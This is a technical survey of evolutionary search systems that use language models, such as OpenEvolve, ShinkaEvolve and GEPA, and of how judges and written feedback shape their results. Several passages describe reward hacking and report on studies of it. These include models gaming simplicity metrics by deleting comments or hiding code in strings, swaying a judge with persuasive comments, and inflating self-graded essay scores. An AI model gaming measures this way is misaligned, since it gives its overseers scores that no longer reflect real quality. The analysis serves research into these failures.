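*Towards Open Evolutionary Agents*, by the AI company Dria, reports 29 experiments with OpenEvolve on 30 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark in which a model tries to make existing programs run faster. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the generator, the evolved programs ran 1.29 times as fast as the originals when the prompt included artifacts and 1.07 times as fast when it did not.

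Adding the artifacts raised the result from 1.07 to 1.29, an improvement of about 21 percent. Dria describes it as a 17 percent improvement, but that figure is the loss from removing the artifacts, measured against 1.29.

The result comes from a single run of each version, and Dria reports high variance between runs. Dria had earlier tried three temperatures, which control how random a model's word choice is, and the runs scored 1.17, 1.29 and 1.02. It then apparently used the best of these as the baseline for later comparisons, including as the run with artifacts here. Part of that run's lead over the run without artifacts may therefore have been luck.

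The way AlgoTune combines the tasks makes chance more important. It takes the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H = \frac{30}{\sum_{i=1}^{30} 1/s_i}.$$

Here s_i is the speedup on task i. A score of 1.29 corresponds to a sum of 23.3 and a score of 1.07 to a sum of 28.0. If one task slowed from its original speed to about a sixth of it, the sum would rise by 5, enough to account for the whole difference. Dria doesn't give per-task results for these two runs, so the artifacts may have helped on many tasks or prevented a failure on one.

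Other changes in the same series had much smaller effects than the drop to 1.07. Doubling the token limit or showing five top programs instead of three gave 1.28, and moving programs between islands more often gave 1.25. This difference makes it plausible that artifacts helped. Error messages and timing data help people debug programs, and they could well help a model too.

However, Dria's artifacts were debugging output from the programs, so the test provides no direct evidence about a judge's comments. The closest evidence is from *Evolution without an Oracle*, where results were worse when the system withheld the judge's suggestions. That experiment was on charts, where a judge can comment on qualities that ordinary code can't easily check. Nobody has published an OpenEvolve run in which the judge's grades stay the same and only its comments change.

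### Measures of simplicity and the case for a judge

The main argument for judges is that they let evolutionary search work on problems without a precise score. Imbue (2026), an AI company with its own evolutionary system, writes that the search needs only candidates that a language model can understand and modify, and at least an approximate way to score them. It suggests that a model's critique can often assess qualities such as a program's complexity or how general its method is. Without a judge, a user would have to leave these qualities out of the score or replace them with something easier to count.

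Google's guidance has become stricter than AlphaEvolve's 2025 paper. Google Cloud now tells users to compute scores deterministically rather than with a language model, so that the same program always gets the same score. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* applies this to the overall score that the search maximises. Written feedback is passed separately, as logs and failure details. A user who followed this advice could still send a judge's comments to the generator, but would keep the judge's grades out of the score that determines which programs survive.

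A deterministic score is repeatable but not necessarily right. A judge that gives the same wrong grade every time would meet the requirement, and so does a crude formula such as a character count. Google Cloud warns that a model will exploit a character count by deleting comments. If comments make up 600 of a program's 2,000 characters, deleting them shortens the program by 30 percent without simplifying the working code.

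Deleting comments also removes text that the generator might have used later. A length penalty therefore limits one source of information the generator has besides the score, because comments then count against a program instead of having no effect. A judge that grades readability may have the opposite effect and fill later prompts with comments.

Google Cloud recommends two better measures of complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, which for a simple function is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The other measure counts the nodes of the abstract syntax tree, the structure a computer builds when it reads the code. Ordinary comments affect neither number. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve can shorten files by up to 50 percent without worsening their performance, so measuring complexity is often useful.

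These measures have loopholes as well. In Python, a program can store a long piece of code as a string and then run it. The string is a single node in the syntax tree, however complicated the code inside it is. A model could also replace a series of decisions with one obscure formula, which lowers the cyclomatic complexity but makes the program harder to understand. A person would notice either trick immediately, and a capable judge probably would too.

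The generator might raise a judge's score by adding a persuasive comment, which wouldn't affect a node count. A user could remove the comments before the judge reads the code, but then the judge couldn't notice whether a comment was helpful or wrong. Combining the judge with a structural measure makes exploitation harder, because a program would have to satisfy both. The user still has to choose weights for the two, and each judgement adds a model call, using compute that could have gone toward another candidate.

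A user can also use the judge only at the end. The search would run on the evaluator's score alone, and the judge or a person would then choose the most readable of, say, the 20 best programs. The judge's preferences could not build up over many rounds, because none of its text or grades would return to the generator. However, all 20 programs might be hard to read. A second search could then simplify one of them, with the evaluator rejecting any version that performs worse.

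## ShinkaEvolve: written summaries shared across the search

OpenEvolve stores a judge's comment with a single program, so the generator reads the comment only when that program is used as a parent. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Sakana AI released in September 2025, also has a language model write about many programs at once. It adds this text to the prompts for later programs, even when the text doesn't discuss their parents. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin call the text a meta-scratchpad in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025).

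### From recent programs to recommendations

ShinkaEvolve keeps its programs in an archive divided into islands. For each new program, it picks an island and chooses a parent from it, favouring programs with high scores and few offspring. The generator reads the parent, its measurements, any written feedback from the evaluator, and several other programs as examples.

Every T generations, a language model updates the scratchpad in three steps:

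1. It summarises the programs that the evaluator has recently scored.
2. It looks for strategies and design principles that the successful programs have in common.
3. It turns these into recommendations, which ShinkaEvolve appends to the generator's prompt.

Lange and colleagues print an example with a part for each step: summaries of individual programs, global insights and recommendations for implementation. In their main test, packing 26 circles into a square, T was 10 and the model could make up to five recommendations at a time. The scratchpad still counts as self-authored context, even though GPT-5-nano wrote it and five other models generated the programs.

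Suppose, for example, that the best programs in generations 31 to 40 all use SLSQP, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, to adjust the circles' positions and sizes together. The model writes that this works better than fixing the positions first, and it recommends SLSQP. In generation 43, the generator receives this recommendation along with a parent program that places its circles by a fixed rule, and it adds SLSQP to the new program.

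The best program in the paper uses SLSQP, but Lange and colleagues do not report whether this came from a recommendation. The generators learned about SLSQP in training, so they could have added it without one.

### A decision before any score exists

A language model also helps decide which programs the evaluator runs at all. ShinkaEvolve turns the editable part of each new program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with the other programs on the island. If e(p) and e(q) are the embeddings of two programs, their similarity is

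$$\mathrm{sim}(p, q) = \frac{e(p) \cdot e(q)}{\lVert e(p) \rVert \, \lVert e(q) \rVert}.$$

If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold (0.95 in the circle-packing test), a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If the model decides it is not, ShinkaEvolve rejects the program without running it.

ShinkaEvolve never tests the programs that its novelty judge rejects, so researchers cannot tell from the records of a search how often the judge was wrong unless they run a sample of the rejected programs. In OpenEvolve, a program still has a test result even when a judge's grade outweighs it.

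A filter is most likely to wrongly reject small but useful changes. Two programs that differ in one constant will often have very similar embeddings, and a judge might dismiss the difference as trivial. Yet Pelleriti and colleagues improved most of the programs they tested by tuning constants alone. But deleted code often reappears later in a search, so a filter can prevent many wasted runs.

With embeddings alone, ShinkaEvolve rejects every program above the threshold. The judge makes this filter more lenient because it can let some of those programs through. It wastes evaluations when it wrongly approves a program, but any program the judge wrongly rejects would also have been rejected using embeddings alone.

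### What the circle-packing tests measured

ShinkaEvolve found a circle packing with a total radius of 2.635983 within 150 generations, slightly above AlphaEvolve's published result. The checker allowed errors of up to one millionth. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by 10⁻⁸ made the packing exactly valid and lowered the total by only 26 × 10⁻⁸. Another run, with an exact checker from the start, reached 2.635978 but needed more programs.

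Lange and colleagues then varied three parts of the system on the same problem.

| Part | Versions compared | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of parent | Always the starting program; always the best program; a weighted draw | The weighted draw did best |
| Choice of generator | GPT-5-nano alone; a fixed mix of models; a mix that shifts towards the more successful models | The shifting mix did best |
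| Novelty filter | None; embeddings alone; embeddings with a judge | Embeddings helped substantially, and the judge added a marginal gain |

Lange and colleagues do not give the number of runs behind these comparisons, and they describe the advantage of the shifting mix over the fixed one as significant in the text but slight in a caption. None of the comparisons removes the scratchpad, so its contribution is unknown, and the system's efficiency is not evidence that written summaries help. Lange and colleagues name the other three parts as their key innovations.

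ShinkaEvolve does not lead in every comparison on this problem either. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results in which ShinkaEvolve reached 2.6001 with Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 100 programs, behind OpenEvolve's 2.6293.

According to Sakana AI's *Core Concepts*, ShinkaEvolve can now also evolve the generator's system prompts. A run may therefore contain two sources of evolving instructions, so anyone testing the scratchpad would have to control for the changing prompts.

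### How a mistaken lesson spreads

A misleading comment inside a program reaches the generator only when ShinkaEvolve samples that program for a prompt. In the circle-packing test, a prompt normally contained a parent and up to six other programs from an archive of 40. If every program were equally likely to appear, a given program would be in about 18 percent of prompts. A recommendation that the system appends to every prompt, however, reaches the generator each time until the next update.

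A scratchpad shared by all islands would weaken the protection that separate islands give against a bad idea. Suppose each summary has a 20 percent chance of steering the generator away from the best method. If four islands each have an independent summary, the chance that all four are steered away is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If they share one summary, the chance is 20 percent, although the average number of islands steered away is the same in both cases.

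Lange and colleagues do not say whether the islands share a scratchpad. They describe its purpose as "knowledge diffusion" and do not mention dividing the summaries by island, which suggests that the islands share one. Sakana AI lists the "optional meta-memory" separately from the state of the islands, but this is not conclusive.

Whether the two islands shared a scratchpad matters for the circle-packing result. The migration rate in that test was zero, so programs did not move between islands, and ShinkaEvolve drew a program's parent and examples from the same island. A shared scratchpad may have been the only way for a discovery on one island to reach the other, so sharing could have been useful even though it also spreads mistakes.

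A model summarizing an evolutionary search can easily draw mistaken lessons because the programs are related. If every successful program descends from one ancestor, they may all share a feature that contributed nothing to their success. The model could mistake that feature for the cause and recommend it in a summary. The feature could then spread to unrelated programs, whereas the stray word "mutant" in Promptbreeder's best prompts spread only by descent.

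A lesson can also keep the search from producing the evidence that would correct it. Suppose 30 percent of new programs use simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. After a few buggy attempts, the scratchpad includes advice against it, and the share falls to 3 percent. The chance that none of the next ten programs uses the method rises from about 3 percent to 74 percent. The model that writes the next summary would then probably have no new evidence about simulated annealing and could easily leave the advice in place.

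Programs with poor scores drop out of the archive, but Lange and colleagues don't describe a way to score recommendations or a rule for withdrawing one that fails. If the model carries old advice into a new summary, the advice can remain after every program that led to it has left the archive. The direct effect is wasted attempts, and ten wasted generations would be about 7 percent of those allotted to circle packing.

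### REFLEX: stored lessons with their own scores

A system can limit how long a bad lesson stays in use by recording what happens when the generator uses it. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) does this in a search for programs that control simulated machines, such as a pendulum that has to swing upright. One model diagnoses a program's failure from an image of its behaviour and, in a separate role, writes the next version.

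When a new program beats its parent, the model extracts a short piece of code and writes a sentence about when to use it. REFLEX stores the pair as a skill. Later diagnoses retrieve up to three skills whose descriptions contain similar words, and the model can adapt them for a new program. Each skill has a utility u, which starts at 1. If Δ is the new program's score minus its parent's, REFLEX updates the utility of every skill that the model reports using:

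$$u \leftarrow \begin{cases} u + \min(\Delta, 1) & \text{if } \Delta > 0, \\ u - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|\Delta|, 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An invalid program counts as Δ = −1. REFLEX retires a skill once its utility falls below −1 and the system has retrieved it at least three times.

This rule is slow to remove harmful skills. A skill that never succeeds drops below −1 only after at least five failures, or after 41 if each failure lowers the score by only 0.1. The rule also relies on the model to report which skills it used. Those skills are then credited with the whole change in score, even if another edit caused it.

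Wang tested whether skills from one task help on another, Acrobot, in which a program swings up a two-link arm. Each version had ten runs of 20 model calls, and all versions used the same random seeds. Higher scores are better.

| Skills available at the start | Mean final score | New programs that used a skill | Improved on parent | Did worse than parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.139 | – | – | – |
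| Two from Pendulum | −0.105 | 58 | 13 | 45 |
| Two from Lunar Lander | −0.118 | 14 | 5 | 9 |

Both sets of skills improved the final score in all ten pairs of runs. Most uses of a skill made a program worse, but Wang explains that selection kept the few useful adaptations. If all the changes were equally large, REFLEX's own rule would still lower the utility of the Pendulum skills, because 13 gains would not offset 45 losses even with each loss counted at half weight. A rule that retires skills for failing often can therefore remove skills that occasionally succeed and help the search.

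The Lunar Lander result is harder to explain. Five improvements can have occurred in at most five of the ten runs, yet all ten beat their counterparts without skills. The other runs may have benefited indirectly, for instance if a weaker program led to a better one later or if the model used a skill without reporting it. Extra code in the prompt might also have helped regardless of its content, a possibility Wang did not check by testing irrelevant skills.

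A separate Acrobot experiment compared stored code, written strategies and no memory over ten matched seeds. The median final scores were −0.1363, −0.1393 and −0.1417 respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The written strategies are the closest equivalent to ShinkaEvolve's recommendations, so this is weak evidence at best that such text helps. REFLEX's main result, that it needs roughly half as many model calls as its rivals, does not isolate the effect of memory, because the ablation in that comparison removed the image-based diagnosis but kept the skills.

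### AgentDiscover: clearing the context and keeping the lessons

Farahbakhsh and colleagues give the language model control over the search. In their AgentDiscover system, a coding agent looks up past attempts in a database, runs experiments and decides which programs to submit. Its context grows as it works, which makes each model call more expensive. They also argue that the agent becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning and less able to change direction.

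AgentDiscover therefore works in sessions. When the agent has stalled, or a fresh start would be cheaper, it writes a lesson and stops. A new agent begins with an empty context but can use the same database, tools and skill files. Its instructions are to read the most recent lessons before submitting anything. It thus inherits the old agent's conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so a mistaken lesson can survive.

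Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that resets helped across their experiments. After more than five candidates without a new best score, a reset raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size. In one run on a task called Cloudcast, every improvement came right after a reset.

These results do not isolate the effect of forgetting. The agent partly chooses when to stop, so the stalls that ended in a reset may have differed from those that did not. A new agent also explores the database before its first submission, which could produce new ideas even in an agent that kept its old context. A controlled test would copy a stalled search and let one agent continue with its context while another started fresh.

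They did use copies to test the meta agent, a second agent that runs between sessions. It compares the records of the search agent's reasoning with the scores, then writes skill files and a strategy for later sessions. It can also save useful database queries.

Two design choices could limit the harm from a mistaken strategy. The meta agent is instructed to advise on how to search and let the search agent choose what to try next, which should make it less likely to rule out a method for everyone. The strategy also goes to only one branch (a series of sessions), and the database records which version each session received, so a researcher could find every session that received bad advice.

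To test the meta agent's guidance, Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran a transaction-scheduling task five times without the meta agent. They copied each run at three points, added one round of guidance to each copy, and let the copy and the original continue for two sessions. This gave 15 pairs, and the two runs in each pair started from the same programs and scores.

| Outcome after the copy | With guidance | Without guidance |
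|---|---|---|
| New best score within two candidates | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| New best score within ten candidates | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Median score of all new candidates | 0.832 | 0.801 |

This comes close to the test for a channel beyond the score, and the early results suggest that the guidance changed what the agent proposed. The evidence that it improved the final result is weaker. The version with guidance finished ahead in ten pairs, level in two and behind in three. If guidance made no difference, a split at least this uneven among the 13 pairs that did not tie would occur about 9 percent of the time even with independent pairs, and these were not fully independent because each original run supplied three of them.

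The experiment also added guidance where there had been none, so its results can't show how much of the benefit came from the advice itself rather than from the extra text or the saved queries. The meta agent, which wrote the guidance, was a stronger model than the search agent, so some of the benefit may have come from what it already knew rather than from lessons it drew from the search. The search agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. The meta agent was Claude Opus 4.6 according to the paper's main text, but Claude Sonnet 5 according to its table of settings.

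## GEPA: written diagnosis compared with scores alone

The guidance in the AgentDiscover experiment may have helped because it included facts from the records of earlier attempts, or because the model that wrote it interpreted those records well. The same question applies to GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which searches for better prompts. After each test, a language model reads a record of what happened, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.

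*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn more from such records than from a single score. The 2026 version compares GEPA with reinforcement learning, which uses scores to adjust a model's weights.

### One round of the search

GEPA can improve systems that call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each step, so a candidate is a complete set of prompts. Each round has five steps:

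1. GEPA picks a candidate from its pool and chooses one of the prompts to revise, taking them in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on three training examples and records the inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. The evaluator scores the results and returns any text it produced along the way, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the records, the scores and the evaluator's text. It looks for the causes of success and failure and writes a new prompt.
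5. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average score rises, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.

GEPA stores the new prompt but not the reasoning behind it, so a mistaken diagnosis can influence later rounds only if the resulting prompt passes a test. Recommendations in ShinkaEvolve's shared summaries face no such test. But GEPA's test is weak because it uses only three examples. If the old and new prompts each had an independent 60 percent chance of success on every example, the new one would score higher about 34 percent of the time. The validation set is more reliable, with 45 to 300 examples in the published experiments.

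GEPA also uses the validation scores to choose parents. It picks them from the Pareto frontier, treating each validation example as a separate score. If f_k is the number of examples on which candidate k has or shares the top score, GEPA picks it with probability

$$\Pr(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

Suppose prompt A succeeds on the first six of eight examples and prompt B only on the last two. A search that always continued from the prompt with the best average score would ignore B. GEPA picks B a quarter of the time, so the model has a chance to build on what B does well.

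### How a privacy prompt changed

One of the test tasks, PUPA, contains private requests from users. A trusted model has to rewrite each request so that a stronger outside model can help without learning anything private. The starting prompt states this goal in two sentences and scores 82.26.

The next prompt that Agrawal and colleagues print scores 90.99. It instructs the model to replace names, dates, places and web addresses with general terms, and to identify the type of task so that the outside model still has enough information to do it. The evaluator's text for PUPA contains only separate scores for answer quality and leaked information, so the specific advice must have come from the requests the model read and from its training.

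A later prompt, which scores 94.44, adds details from particular requests, such as replacing a course code with "an interdisciplinary health minor". The next prompt scores 94.67, a gain equal to about a quarter of one validation example. The last prompt includes a person's full name, apparently from a training request, as an example of what the model should hide. The score measures leaks in the rewritten requests, not in the prompt, so selecting prompts by score does little to remove the name.

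Irrelevant text in a prompt can be harmful. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to search for harmful prompts, GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 76 to 10 percent, mainly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

### Results against reinforcement learning

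The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score above the group's average. Another comparison method, MIPROv2, changes only prompts. It has a model propose instructions, collects worked examples from successful runs, and uses a statistical search guided by the scores to choose a combination of the two.

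The table gives test results for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Task | Text from the evaluator | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several articles | Documents still missing | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer, claims to check against several articles | Documents found and still missing | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | Requirements met and missed | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
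| PUPA, private requests | Marks for quality and leakage | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | None described | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | None described | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to score candidates on the validation set. It made only 17 to 90 calls per task to the model that diagnosed failures.

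Agrawal and colleagues report one result for each method and task, so the table does not show how much results would vary between searches. GEPA leads GRPO by 57 of 300 questions on HotpotQA, too many to be due to chance in the choice of test questions, and by less than one question on LiveBench-Math. On AIME-2025, GRPO leads by nine correct answers out of 150, from 30 questions asked five times each.

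With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average over the same tasks from 53.03 to 65.22. The researchers did not run GRPO on this model. *ESPO* (2026) provides some independent evidence that GEPA's gains are repeatable. In its tests, with three random seeds on seven datasets, GEPA raised average accuracy from 31.12 to 70.91 percent. But the starting prompts were deliberately bad, which left unusual room for improvement.

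### Text, prompts and selection

Unlike GRPO, GEPA uses text as well as numbers, changes prompts instead of weights, and has its own method of choosing parents. Comparing their results therefore cannot show how much each difference contributes.

MIPROv2 changes prompts without a written diagnosis, so it helps separate the effect of changing prompts from that of the diagnosis. It achieved 65 percent of GEPA's gain on HotpotQA and 71 percent on HoVer, where GRPO achieved little. Changing prompts apparently suited these tasks better than the researchers' GRPO training, which adjusted a small set of added weights. But they found a similar gap when GRPO trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer.

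The selection method also made a large difference. Agrawal and colleagues kept the written diagnosis and changed only how GEPA chose parents, using four tasks and Qwen3 8B:

| Choice of parent | Average score | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA's usual method | 61.28 | 12.44 |
| Always the best candidate | 54.89 | 6.05 |
| One of the best four | 53.95 | 5.11 |

Always choosing the best candidate halved GEPA's gain. With this simplest form of selection, written diagnosis did no better than MIPROv2, a search guided by scores, which averages 55.11 on the same four tasks.

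Results with GPT-4.1 Mini also suggest that evaluator text alone does not explain GEPA's lead. TextGrad and Trace, which received largely the same evaluator text as GEPA, averaged 59.14 and 56.30 over the six tasks, compared with 58.67 for MIPROv2 and 65.22 for GEPA.

A version of MIPROv2 without worked examples came within one point of GEPA on HoVer and IFBench. On HotpotQA, it stayed at the starting score of 38 while GEPA reached 69, and this task accounts for nearly two thirds of GEPA's average lead. The evaluator's list of missing documents may have been especially useful there, but none of the paper's comparisons tests this directly by running GEPA with and without the list while keeping the selection method the same.

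### Evaluator text and a model's interpretation

The list of missing documents is evaluator-derived text, which reports what ordinary code observed or looked up. A model's interpretation, by contrast, is a proposed cause or remedy. For example, one evolved HotpotQA prompt describes a search that found the population of a small parish when the question was about the wider region, and advises searching next for the region, such as the Madeira archipelago. The evaluator can identify the missing article, but the model came up with the general rule itself.

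The data-processing argument limits only the interpretation, because evaluator-derived text adds new facts to the record.

In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) tested how much richer feedback helps in a search for drug-like molecules. Their system keeps the best molecule so far and prompts the model with comments on all earlier attempts. The comments draw on chemistry software, databases of known compounds and simulations of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The table gives average scores over six proteins, and higher scores are better.

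| Feedback to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full comments | 9.908 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.168 |
| None, with independent attempts | 8.127 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.805 |

The shuffled comments resemble the real ones in length and style, so their poor result suggests that the content mattered. Lee and colleagues also asked a language model whether new molecules followed the real comments or scrambled ones more closely. It chose the real comments in 81 percent of 400 comparisons, further evidence that the text changed what the generator proposed. But the comments contained facts that the better-or-worse signal did not, so the gain does not show that a model's interpretation was useful.

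More detailed scores can help in the same way. *optimize_anything* (2026), which describes a search tool for prompts, code and other text, compared an evaluator that returned only an overall score with one that also returned separate scores for different aspects of the task. On a prompt for analysing facility support requests, adding the separate scores raised the test result from 82.5 to 86.32. The search also reached a validation score of 0.80 in about 100 rollouts instead of 600.

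### Does writing a diagnosis help?

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the model's interpretation. In one version of the search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet criticised its answers, then its prompt, and then wrote a new prompt. In the other, it read the same questions, answers and answer key and wrote the new prompt directly.

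Over 30 runs of each version, the written criticism helped on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers but made no significant difference on expert science questions or on arithmetic with invented operations. The experiment had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a large effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The model had to interpret the results in both versions, so the comparison tests only whether writing the interpretation down first helps.

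Replacing the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones caused no significant loss on any of the three tasks. Melcer and colleagues think the model mostly learned general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough, rather than lessons from particular questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) describes a GEPA search that fits this explanation. Two prompt rewrites raised a DeepSeek model's validation accuracy on mathematics problems from 85.9 to 91.85 percent. The first added an instruction to give only the boxed answer. The second, which brought most of the gain, added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about the subject.

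A false diagnosis can even raise the score. In one of Melcer and colleagues' runs, a language model acting as critic wrongly claimed that a logic puzzle had a complete solution. The next diagnosis extended this claim to all such puzzles, and the new prompt strongly discouraged the answer "unknown". That answer is sometimes correct, but the model had been giving it too often, so accuracy rose.

### Records about the parts of a program

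In *Component-Aware Feedback*, ordinary code produces the feedback. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, argue that a model's description of an edit is expensive and hard to trust, whereas code can compare two programs exactly. Their system splits each program into named components, which are its functions and its top-level constants. If p is the parent and p′ the new program, it records

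$$C = \{\,n : p[n] \neq p'[n]\,\}, \qquad \Delta = \mu(p') - \mu(p).$$

Here p[n] is the source code of component n, so C lists every component that the edit added, removed or changed. The symbol μ stands for the evaluator's measurements, and Δ is the change in each one. The generator's prompt includes the ten most recent records. When the search stalls, the system also compares programs with the original one, which shows the combined effect of a series of edits.

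Lin and colleagues tested the method on programs that find documents and use a language model to rank them. One recorded edit cut a constant called `DEPTH` from 100 to 50 and changed several other components. The overall score fell from 0.383 to 0.285, and the share of relevant documents found fell from 0.427 to 0.351. The second drop suggests that the program was considering too few documents, which the overall score alone would not reveal. But the record cannot show which change was responsible, so the generator still has to interpret it.

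The prompts still contain text that the models wrote themselves, although no model writes the comparisons or calculates the differences. The generator writes short descriptions of its functions, and some of these appear in the records. A model also proposes new strategies when the search stalls. AdaEvolve, the system to which Lin and colleagues added their records, uses such strategies too. The experiment therefore tests adding the records to model-written text, not replacing that text with them.

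On twelve datasets, with three runs each, the new records raised the average ranking score on held-out queries from 0.323 to 0.346. On ten datasets, the search matched AdaEvolve's final training score after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations. The resulting programs used 34 percent more tokens per query, so part of the gain may have come from extra model calls. When the score included cost, the lead was smaller, 0.305 to 0.296, and the programs used 11 percent fewer tokens than AdaEvolve's.

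Lin and colleagues then separated the extra measurements from the list of changed components on three datasets.

| Feedback | Biology | Coding | Mathematical theorems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve's usual scores | 0.581 | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.358 |
| With extra measurements | 0.635 | 0.208 | 0.302 | 0.382 |
| With extra measurements and changed components | 0.613 | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.403 |

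The extra measurements account for about half of the average gain, mostly from the biology dataset. When the list of changed components was added, results improved on the other two datasets and fell slightly on biology. With three runs per version, these differences between datasets could partly be chance.

The evidence against model-written reflections is much weaker. Lin and colleagues compared their system with ShinkaEvolve on two other tasks. Their system scored 2.617 on packing 26 circles and ShinkaEvolve scored 2.322, but AdaEvolve scored 2.619 without the new records. On a signal-processing task, their system scored 0.698, ShinkaEvolve 0.560 and AdaEvolve 0.651. ShinkaEvolve also chooses parents and filters programs differently, so its lower scores may not be due to its written summaries.

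### What ordinary code could supply

Many of the benefits in these experiments do not require text written by the model itself. Ordinary code can identify a missing document, report an unmet requirement, return separate scores or list the parts of a program that changed. The debugging output in Dria's OpenEvolve test also came from ordinary software.

Code can also look up relevant facts for the feedback. In a preliminary GEPA experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD processor, and the feedback could include passages from technical manuals that code selected by matching error messages. Average use of the processor's vector unit rose from 4.25 to 30.52 percent. Without GEPA, GPT-4o reached 16.33 percent when it was given manual passages while writing the programs, so access to the manuals could account for part of the gain.

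Ordinary code cannot as easily turn several failures into a rule for new cases, such as GEPA's advice about searching for a wider region. Lee and colleagues combine the two approaches in their prompt search. A model compares the results of two prompts and suggests which kinds of question each handles better. A statistical test then discards the suggestions that the results do not support, and the rest go back to the generator.

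This system averaged 62.42 on the four tasks with Qwen3 8B, close to GEPA's published average of 61.28, although it always continued from its best prompt. Lee and colleagues did not test it without the statistical filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

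## When a model's feedback departs from the result it should track

Lee and colleagues could discard a model's unsupported suggestions because they had test results to check them against. Some tasks have no such results. When a language model grades essays, its scores can rise from round to round while human readers see no improvement. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured score without improving what the score should measure.

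### One model as writer and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both judge and author. It commented on the current essay and graded it from 1 to 10 under a fixed rubric, then read the comments and grades and rewrote the essay. Each run lasted five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Each new version replaced the previous one even if it was worse, so the procedure had feedback but no selection.

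Three people graded each version with the same rubric, and nobody graded two versions from the same run. A separate copy of the judge, called the offline judge, also graded each version without seeing the earlier dialogue. Its grades did not go back to the author.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave similar grades to the original essays. The judge's grades then rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. The offline judge, which used the same model and rubric, stayed close to the humans, so the inflation depended on the dialogue. Human grades kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's grades were also too high, but the gap was smaller and the human grades rose in the later rounds.

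In one GPT-3.5 run, the essay was about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge first gave it 5 out of 10 for details and asked for more sensory description. The author mostly rephrased what was there, turning "It was raining very heavily" into a walk "through the heavy rain". The judge raised the grade to 8 and praised the vivid sensory descriptions. Two rounds later, the author returned the essay unchanged, but the grade for details fell from 9 to 7.

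Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see.

| Rounds the author sees | Rounds the judge sees | Gap between judge and human grades with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not significant |

The gap appeared when both roles saw one round but not when one of them saw three, so a longer context alone does not explain it. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. They always used the same model for both roles, so it is unclear from their results whether a different model would have judged better. They also had only 23 essays in each setting and could have missed a smaller gap.

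Running code cannot check a judge's score for an essay, whereas the size of a cap set does not depend on any dialogue. The result therefore applies most directly to program qualities that only a judge grades, such as readability. Even for these qualities, OpenEvolve's judge receives the current program in a fixed prompt, so it is more like the offline judge.

### Shared context in code review

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how context affects models' ratings of code. Models wrote fixes for real software problems. They then rated how likely each fix was to be correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The researchers checked these ratings by running the software's own tests.

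AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up question and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1 percent in a new conversation to 8 percent in a follow-up question and 11 percent in a single reply, mainly because failing fixes got higher ratings.

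When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone was not responsible. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model that it had written the code changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting it reason more did not consistently improve the results.

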